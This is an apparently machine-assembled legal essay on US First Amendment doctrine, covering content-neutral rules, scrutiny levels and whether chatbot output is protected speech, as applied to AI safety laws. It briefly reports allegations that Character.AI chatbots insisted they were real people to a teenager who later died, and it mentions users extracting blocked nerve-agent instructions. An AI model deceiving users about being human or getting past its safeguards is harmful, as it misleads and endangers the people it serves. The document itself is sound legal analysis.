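# Content-neutral rules as a design principle for AI safety regulation

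## What makes a rule content-neutral, and how do courts test it?

A content-neutral rule is a rule about speech that applies, and can be justified, without reference to what the speech says. A limit on a loudspeaker's volume is content-neutral, but a ban on using the loudspeaker to criticize the mayor is not. The idea comes from United States case law on the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. It matters for AI regulation because much of what AI systems do is produce text, images and sound. American courts review content-neutral rules more leniently than rules based on content, so a legislature that wants its AI safety law to survive a lawsuit has a reason to make the law content-neutral if the harm it is addressing allows that.

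Suppose a state worries that chatbots are contributing to eating disorders. It could forbid chatbots to discuss dieting, or forbid any chatbot to send one user more than sixty messages in an hour. Either law would reduce the number of conversations about dieting, but a court would treat them very differently, assuming the First Amendment covers a chatbot's messages at all. The dieting ban restricts a subject because the state thinks it harmful. A court would presume the ban unconstitutional, and the state would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The hourly cap's trigger, meaning the fact that brings the rule into play, is the number of messages, regardless of their subject. The state would still need an important reason for the cap, and the cap could not restrict far more speech than that reason requires. But the state would not have to show that it had chosen the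 least restrictive measure available.

This way of sorting laws is American. European courts that review a restriction on speech ask whether it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The content of the speech affects how they assess proportionality, but it does not determine which test they apply.

### How courts sort rules

The Supreme Court stated the basic principle in *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972). Chicago had banned picketing next to a school during school hours, except for peaceful picketing over a labor dispute at that school. Earl Mosley, who had been picketing a high school with a sign accusing it of racial discrimination, sued and won. The Court wrote that government "has no power to restrict expression because of its message," ideas, subject matter or content. Chicago could protect classrooms from disruption, but not by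 allowing peaceful pickets about a school's labor dispute while banning those about racial discrimination.

That sentence is very broad if read literally. Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025) that "content" must mean something broader than the message, ideas and subject matter listed beside it, and that many limits on AI-generated material are therefore content-based. Later cases do not support so broad a reading. Machine authorship falls outside the definition that courts now use, which the Supreme Court gave in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015): a rule is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed."

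The town of Gilbert, Arizona, sorted outdoor signs into 23 categories by the kind of information they conveyed, and set different limits on size, placement and display time for each. A small church's signs pointing to its Sunday services faced tighter limits than political or ideological signs. Nobody showed that the town disliked the church's views, but a rule that sorts by subject on its face gets the strictest review even if the motive is benign. All nine justices agreed that the code was unconstitutional. According to the casebook chapter *Contemporary Speech Doctrine and the Principle of Content Discrimination*, Justices Kagan and Breyer worried that applying the strictest test to every minor content distinction would overwhelm the courts without serving the test's purpose.

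A viewpoint-based rule is the most suspect kind of content-based rule because it takes a side within a topic. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of draft Chinese rules, reported in April 2023, that would have required companies offering generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" and avoid negative statements about the nation's leaders. A ban on all chatbot talk about politics or dieting would be content-based but not viewpoint-based. A law that let chatbots warn against fasting but forbade them to praise it would be viewpoint-based.

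A speaker-based rule treats some speakers differently from others. A statute that bound only the largest AI developers would be speaker-based. Such rules are not automatically content-based, but courts view them with some suspicion because singling out certain speakers can be an indirect way to favor or suppress certain content. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court restated that strict scrutiny applies when a speaker preference "reflects a content preference," but not when some special characteristic of the speaker justifies the different treatment.

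Justice Alito's concurrence in *Reed* inadvertently raised the question of whether a rule is content-based whenever someone has to read the speech to apply it. He listed sign rules that he considered neutral. The excerpts published by Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal organization that represented the church, include a cap on the total number of signs per mile of road and time limits on signs that advertise a one-time event. An inspector can apply the cap without reading the signs, but has to read a sign to know that it advertises a one-time event.

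*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022) concerned a rule that allowed digital signs advertising something on the premises where they stood, but not digital billboards advertising something elsewhere. A federal appeals court had found the rule content-based because an official has to read a sign to know which kind it is. The Supreme Court called that interpretation of *Reed* "too extreme." The sign's words mattered only for determining where it stood in relation to what it advertised, and a distinction based on location is content-neutral. By the same reasoning, an AI rule is not content-based merely because an official might have to open a file to check whether it carries a machine-readable label. How far this reasoning extends to AI rules is unsettled, since cities have long distinguished between on-premises and off-premises signs and AI regulation has no comparable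 history.

A rule does not become content-based because its burden falls mostly on one topic. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court considered a Massachusetts law that barred people from standing on the public sidewalk within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, with exceptions for patients, staff, emergency workers and passers-by. Most of the people who objected to the law wanted to talk about abortion. The Court nevertheless held that the law was content-neutral, because a person broke it "merely by standing in a buffer zone," whatever they said there. Massachusetts still lost under the easier test that applies to content-neutral rules, because the law closed stretches of sidewalk to quiet conversation as well as to obstruction, and the state had not seriously tried narrower tools.

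An exemption based on subject matter can make an otherwise neutral rule content-based. Virginia limited users under sixteen to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changed the limit. On its own, such a limit seems as content-neutral as an hourly message cap. But the statute's definition of a platform excluded services consisting primarily of news, sports, entertainment or e-commerce, among others. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held the limit content-based because its application depended on subject matter. The court distinguished *McCullen* because the Massachusetts law in that case did not refer to content at all.

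When a rule's text is neutral, a court also looks at the reasons behind it. If the government cannot justify the rule without referring to what people say, or adopted it because it disagreed with what they say, the court treats the rule as content-based despite its wording. The hourly cap on chatbot messages would likely be treated as content-based if its sponsors had defended it as a way to stop the spread of political views they considered wrong.

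### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts do not always choose between these two tests. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement or speech integral to crime. A law limited to such speech needs only a rational basis, meaning that a court upholds it if any conceivable set of facts could make it reasonable. For laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only as a side effect, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review. Courts apply a separate line of cases to compelled speech, such as a label or warning that the law requires.

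Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based rules. The government must name a compelling interest, such as protecting children, and prove that its rule is the least restrictive means of serving it. A challenger can therefore win by pointing to a milder alternative that would work as well. In the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the test works only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances." He counted one First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it; that law banned material support for foreign terrorist organizations. Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, called the test "highly rigorous but not fatal."

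Courts test content-neutral rules under intermediate scrutiny. The rule must advance "important governmental interests unrelated to the suppression of free speech," and it must not "burden substantially more speech than necessary" to further them. Both 2025 decisions use this wording, which the Court took from a 1997 case about cable television. Despite the word "necessary," tailoring, meaning how closely a rule's reach fits the harm it is meant to prevent, does not have to be perfect. It is enough that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule, and that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than the aim requires. A rule can pass even if a less restrictive alternative exists.

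*Paxton* shows that the level of scrutiny can decide a case. Texas required commercial websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning among other things that Texas could instead encourage parents to install filtering software. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, even assuming that filters would work equally well or better.

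The majority applied the test for neutral rules to Texas's law about sexual material because it reasoned that such material is obscene from a minor's perspective, that states may keep it from minors, and that checking ages is an ordinary part of doing so. It therefore treated the burden on adults, who have a right to see the material, as only incidental. Kagan thought this was wrong because Texas had defined the speech by its content and burdened adults' access to it. Either way, the majority's reasoning applies only to speech that is unprotected for at least part of the audience. Speech about dieting is protected for teenagers as well as adults, and so were the violent video games that California tried to keep from minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case the state lost under strict scrutiny.

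*TikTok* is the better guide to writing a neutral rule. Congress had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the app or lose the services that kept it running in the United States. The justices were not sure that the First Amendment applied to a law about corporate control, but they assumed without deciding that it did. They found that the law, on its face, applied to TikTok because a foreign adversary controlled the platform, not because of anything people posted there. The law was justified as a way to keep the Chinese government from collecting the data of 170 million American users, which the justices called "decidedly content agnostic."

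The Supreme Court then applied the test. TikTok did not dispute that the government's interest was important. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court deferred to Congress's contrary prediction as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. TikTok also argued that other apps collect as much data. The Court replied that government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop." TikTok proposed alternatives as well, but the Court left the choice to the government.

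Congress also worried that China might secretly manipulate what TikTok showed people, which looks much more like a concern about content. The justices avoided deciding which test applies to a law with mixed motives, because the record persuaded them that Congress would have passed this one over the data concern alone. If a law has both kinds of reason behind it, its drafters should therefore make sure that the neutral one is strong enough to justify the law by itself and that the legislative record shows this. The decision should not be read much more broadly, because the justices issued it a week after oral argument, stressed its narrowness, and relied on the deference that courts give the government in national security matters. A state that caps chatbot messages to protect teenagers' sleep can't expect courts to defer to its predictions in the same way.

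The Court usually justifies its more lenient treatment of content-neutral rules by saying that they carry less risk of "excising certain ideas or viewpoints from the public dialogue." A government that can ban topics can protect itself from criticism or settle an argument by silencing one side. A decibel limit is much harder to use this way because it applies equally to the mayor's supporters and opponents. Kagan's concurrence in *Reed* made the same point in terms of a marketplace of ideas, and added that a rule that singles out a subject may well reflect hostility or favoritism toward what people say about it. *TikTok* offers a way to check for these problems. The petitioners there could not "avoid or mitigate" the law's effects by changing what they said. A rule that speakers can escape by changing the subject pressures them to do so, whereas the hourly message cap applies whatever they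 discuss.

The argument concerns distortion more than the quantity of speech lost. The TikTok law threatened to shut down a platform on which Americans had uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos in one year, far more speech than most content-based rules affect, yet it received the lighter test, intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, courts consider the quantity of speech lost when they assess tailoring, so how seriously they take tailoring matters a great deal.

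### Concert sound in Central Park

The classic case on tailoring, the Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), concerns a time, place and manner rule, which is a content-neutral limit on when, where or how people may speak. Besides being tailored, such a rule must leave people ample other ways to communicate.

Rock Against Racism, an association that promoted antiracist views, held a yearly program of speeches and rock music at an open-air bandshell in New York's Central Park, using its own sound equipment and technicians. The bandshell is next to the Sheep Meadow, which the city had set aside for quiet activities such as reading, and the apartments of Central Park West are just beyond the meadow. People complained about the noise. In 1984 the city monitored sound levels at the edge of the concert ground, issued two citations for excessive volume, and finally cut the power, and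 the audience became abusive. Some other sponsors' concerts were too quiet because their equipment was too weak or their technicians too inexperienced, and crowds who could not hear properly grew unruly.

The city considered a fixed decibel limit but rejected it because the effect of a given sound level on listeners changes with air temperature, foliage and audience size. It also rejected putting its own technician in charge of each sponsor's unfamiliar equipment. Instead, it required every performer to use a sound system and a technician that the city supplied. Rock Against Racism argued that this gave the government control over its music.

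To decide whether the rule was neutral, the Supreme Court looked at the city's purpose, which Justice Kennedy's majority opinion called "the controlling consideration." The city's main purpose was to keep noise out of the meadow and the apartments, which has nothing to do with content. Its other purpose, good sound quality, was more delicate because, as Kennedy acknowledged, a city that imposed its own taste in sound on musicians would raise serious First Amendment concerns. The rule passed because the city's technician deferred to the sponsor on the mix, meaning the balance of treble and bass or of voices and instruments, and conferred with the sponsor before turning anything down. Since *Reed*, courts consider the government's purpose only after finding the text of a rule neutral.

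The city's interest was easy to establish, since the Court had long accepted that cities may protect people from unwelcome noise, even in parks and streets. The dispute was over whether the rule was narrowly tailored to that interest. The appeals court had struck it down because the city could control volume in less intrusive ways, such as ordering the group's own technician to stay under a limit, installing a device that capped the volume, or, as a last resort, cutting the power. Kennedy held that a content-neutral rule need not be the least restrictive option. Complaints about past concerts showed that the city would achieve its aim less well without the rule, and since performers kept control of their mix, the rule was not substantially broader than the aim required. It did not matter that Rock Against Racism had never suffered from weak amplification, because a court judges a rule by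 the overall problem it addresses, which here involved all the different users of the bandshell, rather than by one performer's case.

In one paragraph, the Court found that the rule left open alternative channels of communication. Anyone could still perform at the bandshell at the same time and say or play whatever they liked. Lower volume might mean a smaller audience, but nobody had shown that the remaining ways of reaching people were inadequate.

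Justice Marshall dissented, joined by Justices Brennan and Stevens. He agreed that the rule was neutral and that noise is a real problem, but objected that the majority had replaced scrutiny with "mandatory deference." In 1939 the Court had struck down bans on handing out leaflets in the street because a city could punish the people who littered instead, even though a ban was the most effective way to prevent litter. Under the majority's test, Marshall thought, a city could defend such a ban by saying that litter would be worse without it. The majority said that a rule fails if a substantial portion of its burden does nothing to advance its goals, and *McCullen* later gave that limit some force. But the test still has the weakness Marshall identified, because a court that doesn't compare a rule with its alternatives has trouble saying how much of the burden is excessive.

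### Types of challenge

The kind of lawsuit often affects the outcome as much as the level of scrutiny does. In an as-applied challenge, a party argues that a law is unconstitutional as applied to that party. In a facial challenge, the party attacks the law as a whole. *TikTok* was an as-applied challenge. Another part of the Act exempted companies whose apps exist mainly for product, business or travel reviews, which TikTok called a content distinction. The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether it was one, because the exemption had no bearing on the provisions that named TikTok. In the Virginia case, by contrast, the trade association NetChoice brought a facial challenge, and the exemptions determined the outcome.

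A facial challenge is normally harder to win because the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantially out of proportion to its lawful ones, not just that a few exist. In *Paxton*, the websites complained that Texas might make them check ages even for pages with no sexual content. The Supreme Court said this complaint could not invalidate the whole statute because the websites had not tried to show how many sites would separate their sexual material from the rest if they could.

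The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let NetChoice skip this weighing. Every application of the one-hour limit depended on a definition that sorted services by topic, so in the judge's view every application had the same defect. This shortcut for challengers fits a little uneasily with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court insisted that lower courts work through the full range of a law's applications. If a law's text draws no topical line, challengers can't take this shortcut and have to argue about tailoring, probably for many different services.

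Companies usually sue before a law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law while the case continues. The challenger has to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, the other three factors usually follow from the likelihood of winning. Many recent rulings on online speech, including *NetChoice v. Jones*, are decisions on preliminary injunctions, and *Paxton* reached the Supreme Court as a dispute over one. At this stage the judge is predicting the outcome, often from a thin record, and can be wrong. Rock Against Racism won a preliminary injunction in May 1986 and used its own loudspeakers at that year's concert, which drew new complaints from the neighbors, but it lost the case three years later.

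## Does the output of an AI system count as protected speech?

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects the text and images that an AI system produces, and legal scholars disagree sharply. If it does not, a state needs only a rational reason to forbid chatbots to discuss dieting. Legislators might still prefer an hourly cap on messages as a matter of policy, perhaps because they don't trust officials to decide which topics to forbid. If the First Amendment does protect the output, the choice between a cap and a topic ban determines which test the law has to pass, and probably whether courts uphold it.

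Some rules raise First Amendment questions whether or not AI output is protected speech. A law that makes a developer publish a safety report compels the developer's speech, and a law that stops a person from posting a chatbot-written slogan restricts that person's speech. But Sunstein points out that extortion, libel and false advertising get no more protection when they come from a machine than when they come from a person. The dispute is over whether government may control what a system generates for a willing user on a subject people are free to discuss.

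### The case for protection

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, lean toward treating AI output as protected speech. They concede that an AI program has no constitutional rights and, as far as anyone can tell, no self to express, so the rights must belong to people or companies. The paper considers the rights of developers, users who read the output, and users who speak with the program's help.

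A developer chooses what to train a model on and which answers to reward, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets newsroom procedures, so the output is indirectly the company's attempt to give reliable answers. Volokh and colleagues admit that this argument may be too broad, since a company's hiring and budget decisions also influence what it publishes, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions. The company's employees also have not written most of the output, or even seen it. The legal scholar Dan Burk has compared such output to patterns in clouds, in which people can find meaning although nobody put it there. Volokh and colleagues reply that developers intend to produce content that people understand, and train their models toward some kinds of content and away from others. They do not resolve the developer's claim because they think the users' rights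 may make that unnecessary.

The argument they consider strongest rests on listeners' rights. The Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information and ideas, and it has sometimes protected speech largely for the audience's sake. Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a federal law requiring the Post Office to hold certain foreign mail that officials judged to be communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. It was unclear whether a foreign government that mailed pamphlets had any First Amendment rights, but the Court held that the law infringed the rights of the Americans to whom the mail was addressed. Similarly, courts sometimes hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet a state could not ban Aristotle's works. If value to the audience is enough for protection, a chatbot's explanation of climate policy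 qualifies as easily as a pamphlet.

Users also speak with the help of AI systems when they draft, edit or research something they intend to publish. Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects people who record the police in public. The owner of a camera can show the recording to others, even though the camera itself doesn't speak. Volokh and colleagues regard an AI system as the same kind of tool and would give it the full protection that courts have extended to film, cable television and the internet.

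Sunstein also relies mainly on the rights of the people who use AI, and he applies them to particular laws. If Congress forbade AI systems to produce negative statements about the president, the law would be viewpoint-based and almost certainly invalid. A ban on AI discussions of foreign policy would be content-based, and a court would presume it unconstitutional. If the sponsors wanted to silence criticism of current policy, Sunstein would treat the ban as viewpoint-based too. He applies the same reasoning to the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to yes-or-no questions. In his view, a law that made it answer yes whenever someone asked if the president would be reelected would be unconstitutional because of the rights of the people who play with it.

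Sunstein's examples of content-neutral rules include a pause on AI, a ban on certain kinds of system and a privacy requirement. He is sure that a public university may forbid students to use language models on exams, and he thinks a court would probably uphold a law barring any model that violated general privacy law. But he expects a court would strike down a law that let people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 in the evening, or only in gas stations. Both rules are content-neutral, but it is hard to imagine an important interest that they would serve. He also considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear from an AI system when no human is speaking.

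### Salib's argument that the output is nobody's protected speech

Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), disagrees. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, thinks effective safety laws will have to control outputs directly and worries that strict scrutiny would cripple them. He argues by elimination. Speech gets the First Amendment's full protection only if it belongs to someone with First Amendment rights, so he asks whose speech a modern generative model's output could be.

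Salib first argues that a model's output is not its developers' speech. The designer of a video game can build it to convey a message. In *Papers, Please*, the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state, and the designer has to keep any randomly generated scenes from diluting or contradicting the story. Developers of large language models, by contrast, want a system that can produce text on nearly any subject. Most of that text concerns matters they know nothing about, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, and some of it expresses opinions they reject. They also could not easily make the model stick to a message of their own, because it learns its rules from enormous quantities of data and nobody can fully interpret what it has learned. Developers can train a model to be civil and helpful, but Salib compares this to parents teaching a child to be kind, which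 does not make the child's words the parents' speech.

Salib next considers whether a chatbot's output is the user's speech. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which is not in the traditional recipe. The mistake is Betty's, so the poem is her speech, not Amber's. Someone who prompts a chatbot is in Amber's position. If Amber posts the poem, she adopts it as her own speech, but a limit on what a model may generate takes effect before a user can do that. Salib allows a few exceptions, such as a request to repeat the user's own words exactly.

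The AI system itself has no First Amendment rights because the Constitution does not protect even most human beings. A Belgian professor in Belgium has no First Amendment claim if the United States government censors him, even if he has a great deal to contribute to American debate. In 1983, a federal appeals court refused to extend the Bill of Rights to a talking cat. Salib reads the Supreme Court's cases as giving corporations speech rights only so that people don't lose theirs by organizing as a corporation. On that reading, an AI company can't claim the output as protected speech if none of the people who make up the company could.

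The step about developers is the easiest to challenge. Developers aim for breadth, but they also decide what a model should refuse and how it should handle contested subjects. Volokh and colleagues mention one group of researchers who gave their model a written "constitution" for this purpose. A law that ordered a developer to reverse those decisions would interfere with something much like editing. But this objection has little force for output that nobody chose or wanted. If a developer has tried to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent and a user extracts the explanation anyway, the developer can hardly call it its own message. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for dangerous outputs like this one, which are the ones that worry him most.

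Salib still thinks the First Amendment can limit how the government regulates output. He thinks a model can be a tool for human speech, like a loudspeaker, and that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict it in that role. More often, he thinks, output resembles the speech of someone who has no constitutional rights but whom Americans have some right to hear. The output's protection then depends on how strong that right is.

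### How strong is the right to listen?

Salib and Sunstein both rely on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) but read it very differently. Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, had been invited to speak at American universities, but the attorney general refused to waive a law that barred advocates of world communism from the country. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter. The Supreme Court agreed that the professors who had invited him had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but it ruled against them because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping him out.

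Salib takes this as the general standard for cases where the listener has rights and the speaker has none. If he is right, a state needs only a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict AI output, even by topic. Sunstein thinks the government won because control over the border is a special power of sovereign nations. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government failed to deport a foreign-born union organizer over his ties to communism. The government wanted to keep out or remove both men as foreigners, but the organizer had speech rights because he lived in the United States. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court upheld a California rule that prevented journalists from interviewing prisoners of their choice face to face. The prisoners had no right to such interviews, and the Court deferred to the prison officials.

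These cases give the argument only limited support. Courts defer to immigration and prison officials for reasons unrelated to who is speaking, and they have long treated the deportation of a resident differently from the exclusion of someone abroad. The rule in *Pell* was also content-neutral, applying whatever the journalist and the prisoner wanted to discuss, and the Court relied on that fact. *Pell* is decent authority for lenient review of content-neutral limits on listening, but it gives little support to a state that wants to ban a topic.

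*Lamont* is a more serious problem for Salib. He says in a footnote that the case was mainly about a government that forced dissidents to identify themselves. He is partly right, since the Court objected to the requirement that people request the mail in writing. But that requirement was unconstitutional because it burdened a right to receive the mail, and if the government may not demand a postcard, it presumably may not withhold the mail altogether. Sunstein and Volokh and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. The main uncertainty is whether a court would decide that the right to listen depends on human authorship, since people had composed everything in these cases, including the propaganda.

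### A court confronts the question

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced this question in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she said had supplied technology for the app. She alleged that Sewell had become addicted to the app and that it was defective because its characters imitated human mannerisms and often insisted that they were real people. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' output was speech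 and that users had a right to receive it.

Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, just as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway asked how they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. She let most of the claims proceed, including the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

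The judge in the Character AI case was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, assuming that everything in the complaint was true, and she did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. The defendants may also have weakened their own case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes them for asserting a right to receive content without saying who had created it. *Lamont* suggests that a listener's right need not depend on the speaker's rights, but a person had clearly written the pamphlets in that case.

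In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) objects to Garcia's framing of her claims as complaints about design. In his view, the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, so liability would be content-based whatever the label. This seems too sweeping, because some of her allegations concern features that would be the same in any conversation, such as the animated dots that made a character appear to be typing. His description fits her allegations about the conversations themselves much better.

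Lawyers and advocates were divided on the question too. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, described chatbot output as "purely a process of statistical correlation." Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that without protection a government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, thought that calling the output speech would not settle much, because incitement and threats are also speech and the First Amendment does not protect them.

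Defendants in federal court usually can't appeal a ruling like Conway's until the case ends. In June 2025, the free-speech organization FIRE asked her, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), to allow an immediate appeal because early rulings on a new medium tend to shape later ones. The parties instead agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Law360's case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which no other court has to follow. The law firm Davis+Gilbert, in *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

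### What *Moody* decided about algorithms

Conway compared the case before her with Supreme Court decisions including *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of services like Facebook and YouTube. She wrote that a platform engages in expression when it removes and ranks posts according to its own content standards, much like a newspaper editor choosing which articles to run. She added that Texas could not justify its law by a wish to correct the balance of viewpoints in those feeds, because that interest is related to the suppression of speech and so fails even intermediate scrutiny.

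The majority thought it made no difference that the platforms let most posts through. That weakens Salib's argument from breadth, because an operator can carry nearly every kind of message and still express something by what it leaves out. By analogy, a developer would have a good claim if a state ordered it to make its model produce material it had trained the model to refuse. The analogy is much weaker when a state restricts output that the developer never reviewed. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content as well as content moderation. Mei regrets this, arguing that the Court's growing concern for editorial autonomy threatens to make the First Amendment a veto on regulation generally.

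The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, without regard to any content standards. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, explained in a concurrence why such feeds might be different. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision even though software does most of the deleting. But an algorithm might instead show each user whatever it predicts that user will like, or the owners might tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine what is hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had made an expressive choice in those cases, but she did not answer. A court in California has since called a personalized feed a "mirror."

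A chatbot resembles both kinds of feed. Its refusals may follow a policy that people at the company wrote, while most of its answers depend on what the user typed and on patterns that nobody at the company selected. But Barrett's doubts concern the company's rights as a speaker, so a court could share all of them and still protect the output for the sake of the people who want to read it.

### Drafting a law while the question is open

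A legislator writing a chatbot law now can't know which of these views the courts will adopt. If courts decide that output is not speech, the ban on dieting talk and the hourly message cap are probably both valid. If they decide that it is fully protected, the ban will probably be struck down, but the cap faces only intermediate scrutiny and can survive if a good record supports it. Lyons expects courts to treat actual proposals similarly. He thinks limits on pro-anorexia or self-harm messages would probably be struck down, while privacy requirements, disclosure mandates and neutral age checks would have a meaningful chance of surviving.

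A neutral rule also lets judges avoid deciding whether AI output is protected speech. A judge can assume that the First Amendment applies and still uphold a message cap, as the Supreme Court did with the law in *TikTok*. Upholding a topic ban this way would be much harder, because the judge would have to find that it satisfied strict scrutiny.

This caution can leave users less protected. An hourly cap might have shortened Sewell Setzer's conversations, but it would not have changed the content of the chatbots' messages. And if Salib is right, a state that wrote only neutral rules will have given up more direct protection for no constitutional benefit. A legislature that wants both kinds of rule can put them in separate sections and provide that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. It should also give the neutral section its own definitions, because Virginia's one-hour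 limit on social media failed over a definition that sorted services by subject.

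## What do noise, broadcasting and telephone rules show about regulating delivery?

American lawmakers regulated how speech reaches people long before chatbots existed. Cities restricted loudspeakers, Congress rationed radio frequencies and required cable companies to carry local stations, and a federal statute has restricted recorded telephone calls since 1991. Courts upheld some of these rules and struck down others, often because of drafting choices that would matter just as much in a cap on chatbot messages. Some of the best-known rules in these fields are not content-neutral, so they are poor models for a neutral AI law even where courts upheld them.

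### Loudspeakers

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Saia v. New York* (1948), a Jehovah's Witnesses minister challenged his conviction for using a loudspeaker without a permit. Lockport, New York, banned amplifiers that cast sound onto public places unless the police chief gave permission. The minister had obtained a permit to broadcast Sunday lectures in a park from equipment on top of his car. When the permit expired, the chief refused to issue another because people had complained. The minister broadcast without one four times, and a local court fined him and sentenced him to jail.

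The Court struck down the permit requirement by five votes to four because the ordinance gave the chief no standards for his decisions. Witnesses had said that the sound, not the sermons, annoyed them. Justice Douglas was worried about later cases, because "[a]nnoyance at ideas can be cloaked in annoyance at sound." He wrote that a city could limit decibels or control the hours and places of public discussion. The ordinance also allowed the chief to give permission only for news, matters of public concern and athletic activities. The Court did not discuss this second flaw, but since *Reed* a court would probably treat that list as a content distinction.

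Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought that complaints were a good reason to refuse a permit and that courts could correct a chief who abused his power. Justice Jackson asked why a city that may regulate decibels may not "prescribe zero decibels" in some places, such as a park with picnic tables and a children's wading pool. As his question suggests, a legislature can set a measurable limit so low that it amounts to a ban. A cap of one chatbot message a day would be measurable, but it would almost certainly fail for poor tailoring.

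Less than eight months later, in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction under an ordinance in Trenton, New Jersey. Kovacs had played music and spoken from a sound truck, apparently about a local labor dispute. The ordinance barred from the streets any sound truck or amplifier that emitted "loud and raucous noises." Justice Reed wrote that everyday use had given those words a clear enough meaning. He reasoned that a pedestrian can refuse a leaflet but can hardly escape a loudspeaker, and that Kovacs could still talk, print and hand out pamphlets. He added that a citywide ban on all amplification would probably be unconstitutional. Unlike Lockport, Trenton did not have an official decide in advance who could use a loudspeaker.

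The two cases don't fit together as neatly as this suggests. Reed wrote for only three justices in *Kovacs*. Benson and Resnick (1949) pointed out in *Sound Amplifiers Reconsidered* that the case produced five separate opinions and no majority. Justice Black objected in dissent that nobody had charged Kovacs with making a loud and raucous noise, or offered evidence that he had. Jackson voted to uphold the conviction but agreed with Black that the decision repudiated *Saia*. He predicted that the two decisions would "pretty hopelessly confuse municipal authorities."

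"Loud and raucous" is also not a measurement, since a police officer has to judge it by ear. The case for a measurable limit therefore comes from Douglas's recommendation in *Saia*, not from the rule the Court upheld in *Kovacs*. The Constitution doesn't require a number, and in the Central Park case the Court upheld a rule that put a city technician at the controls. But a number is safer, because speakers can tell in advance whether they are complying, and an official who dislikes what they say has little room to act on that dislike. A state that let an agency license whichever chatbots it considered suitable for the public would be giving the agency much the same power as Lockport's police chief. An hourly cap of sixty messages would not give an agency that power, although the state would have to explain why it chose sixty.

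### Radio, television and the internet

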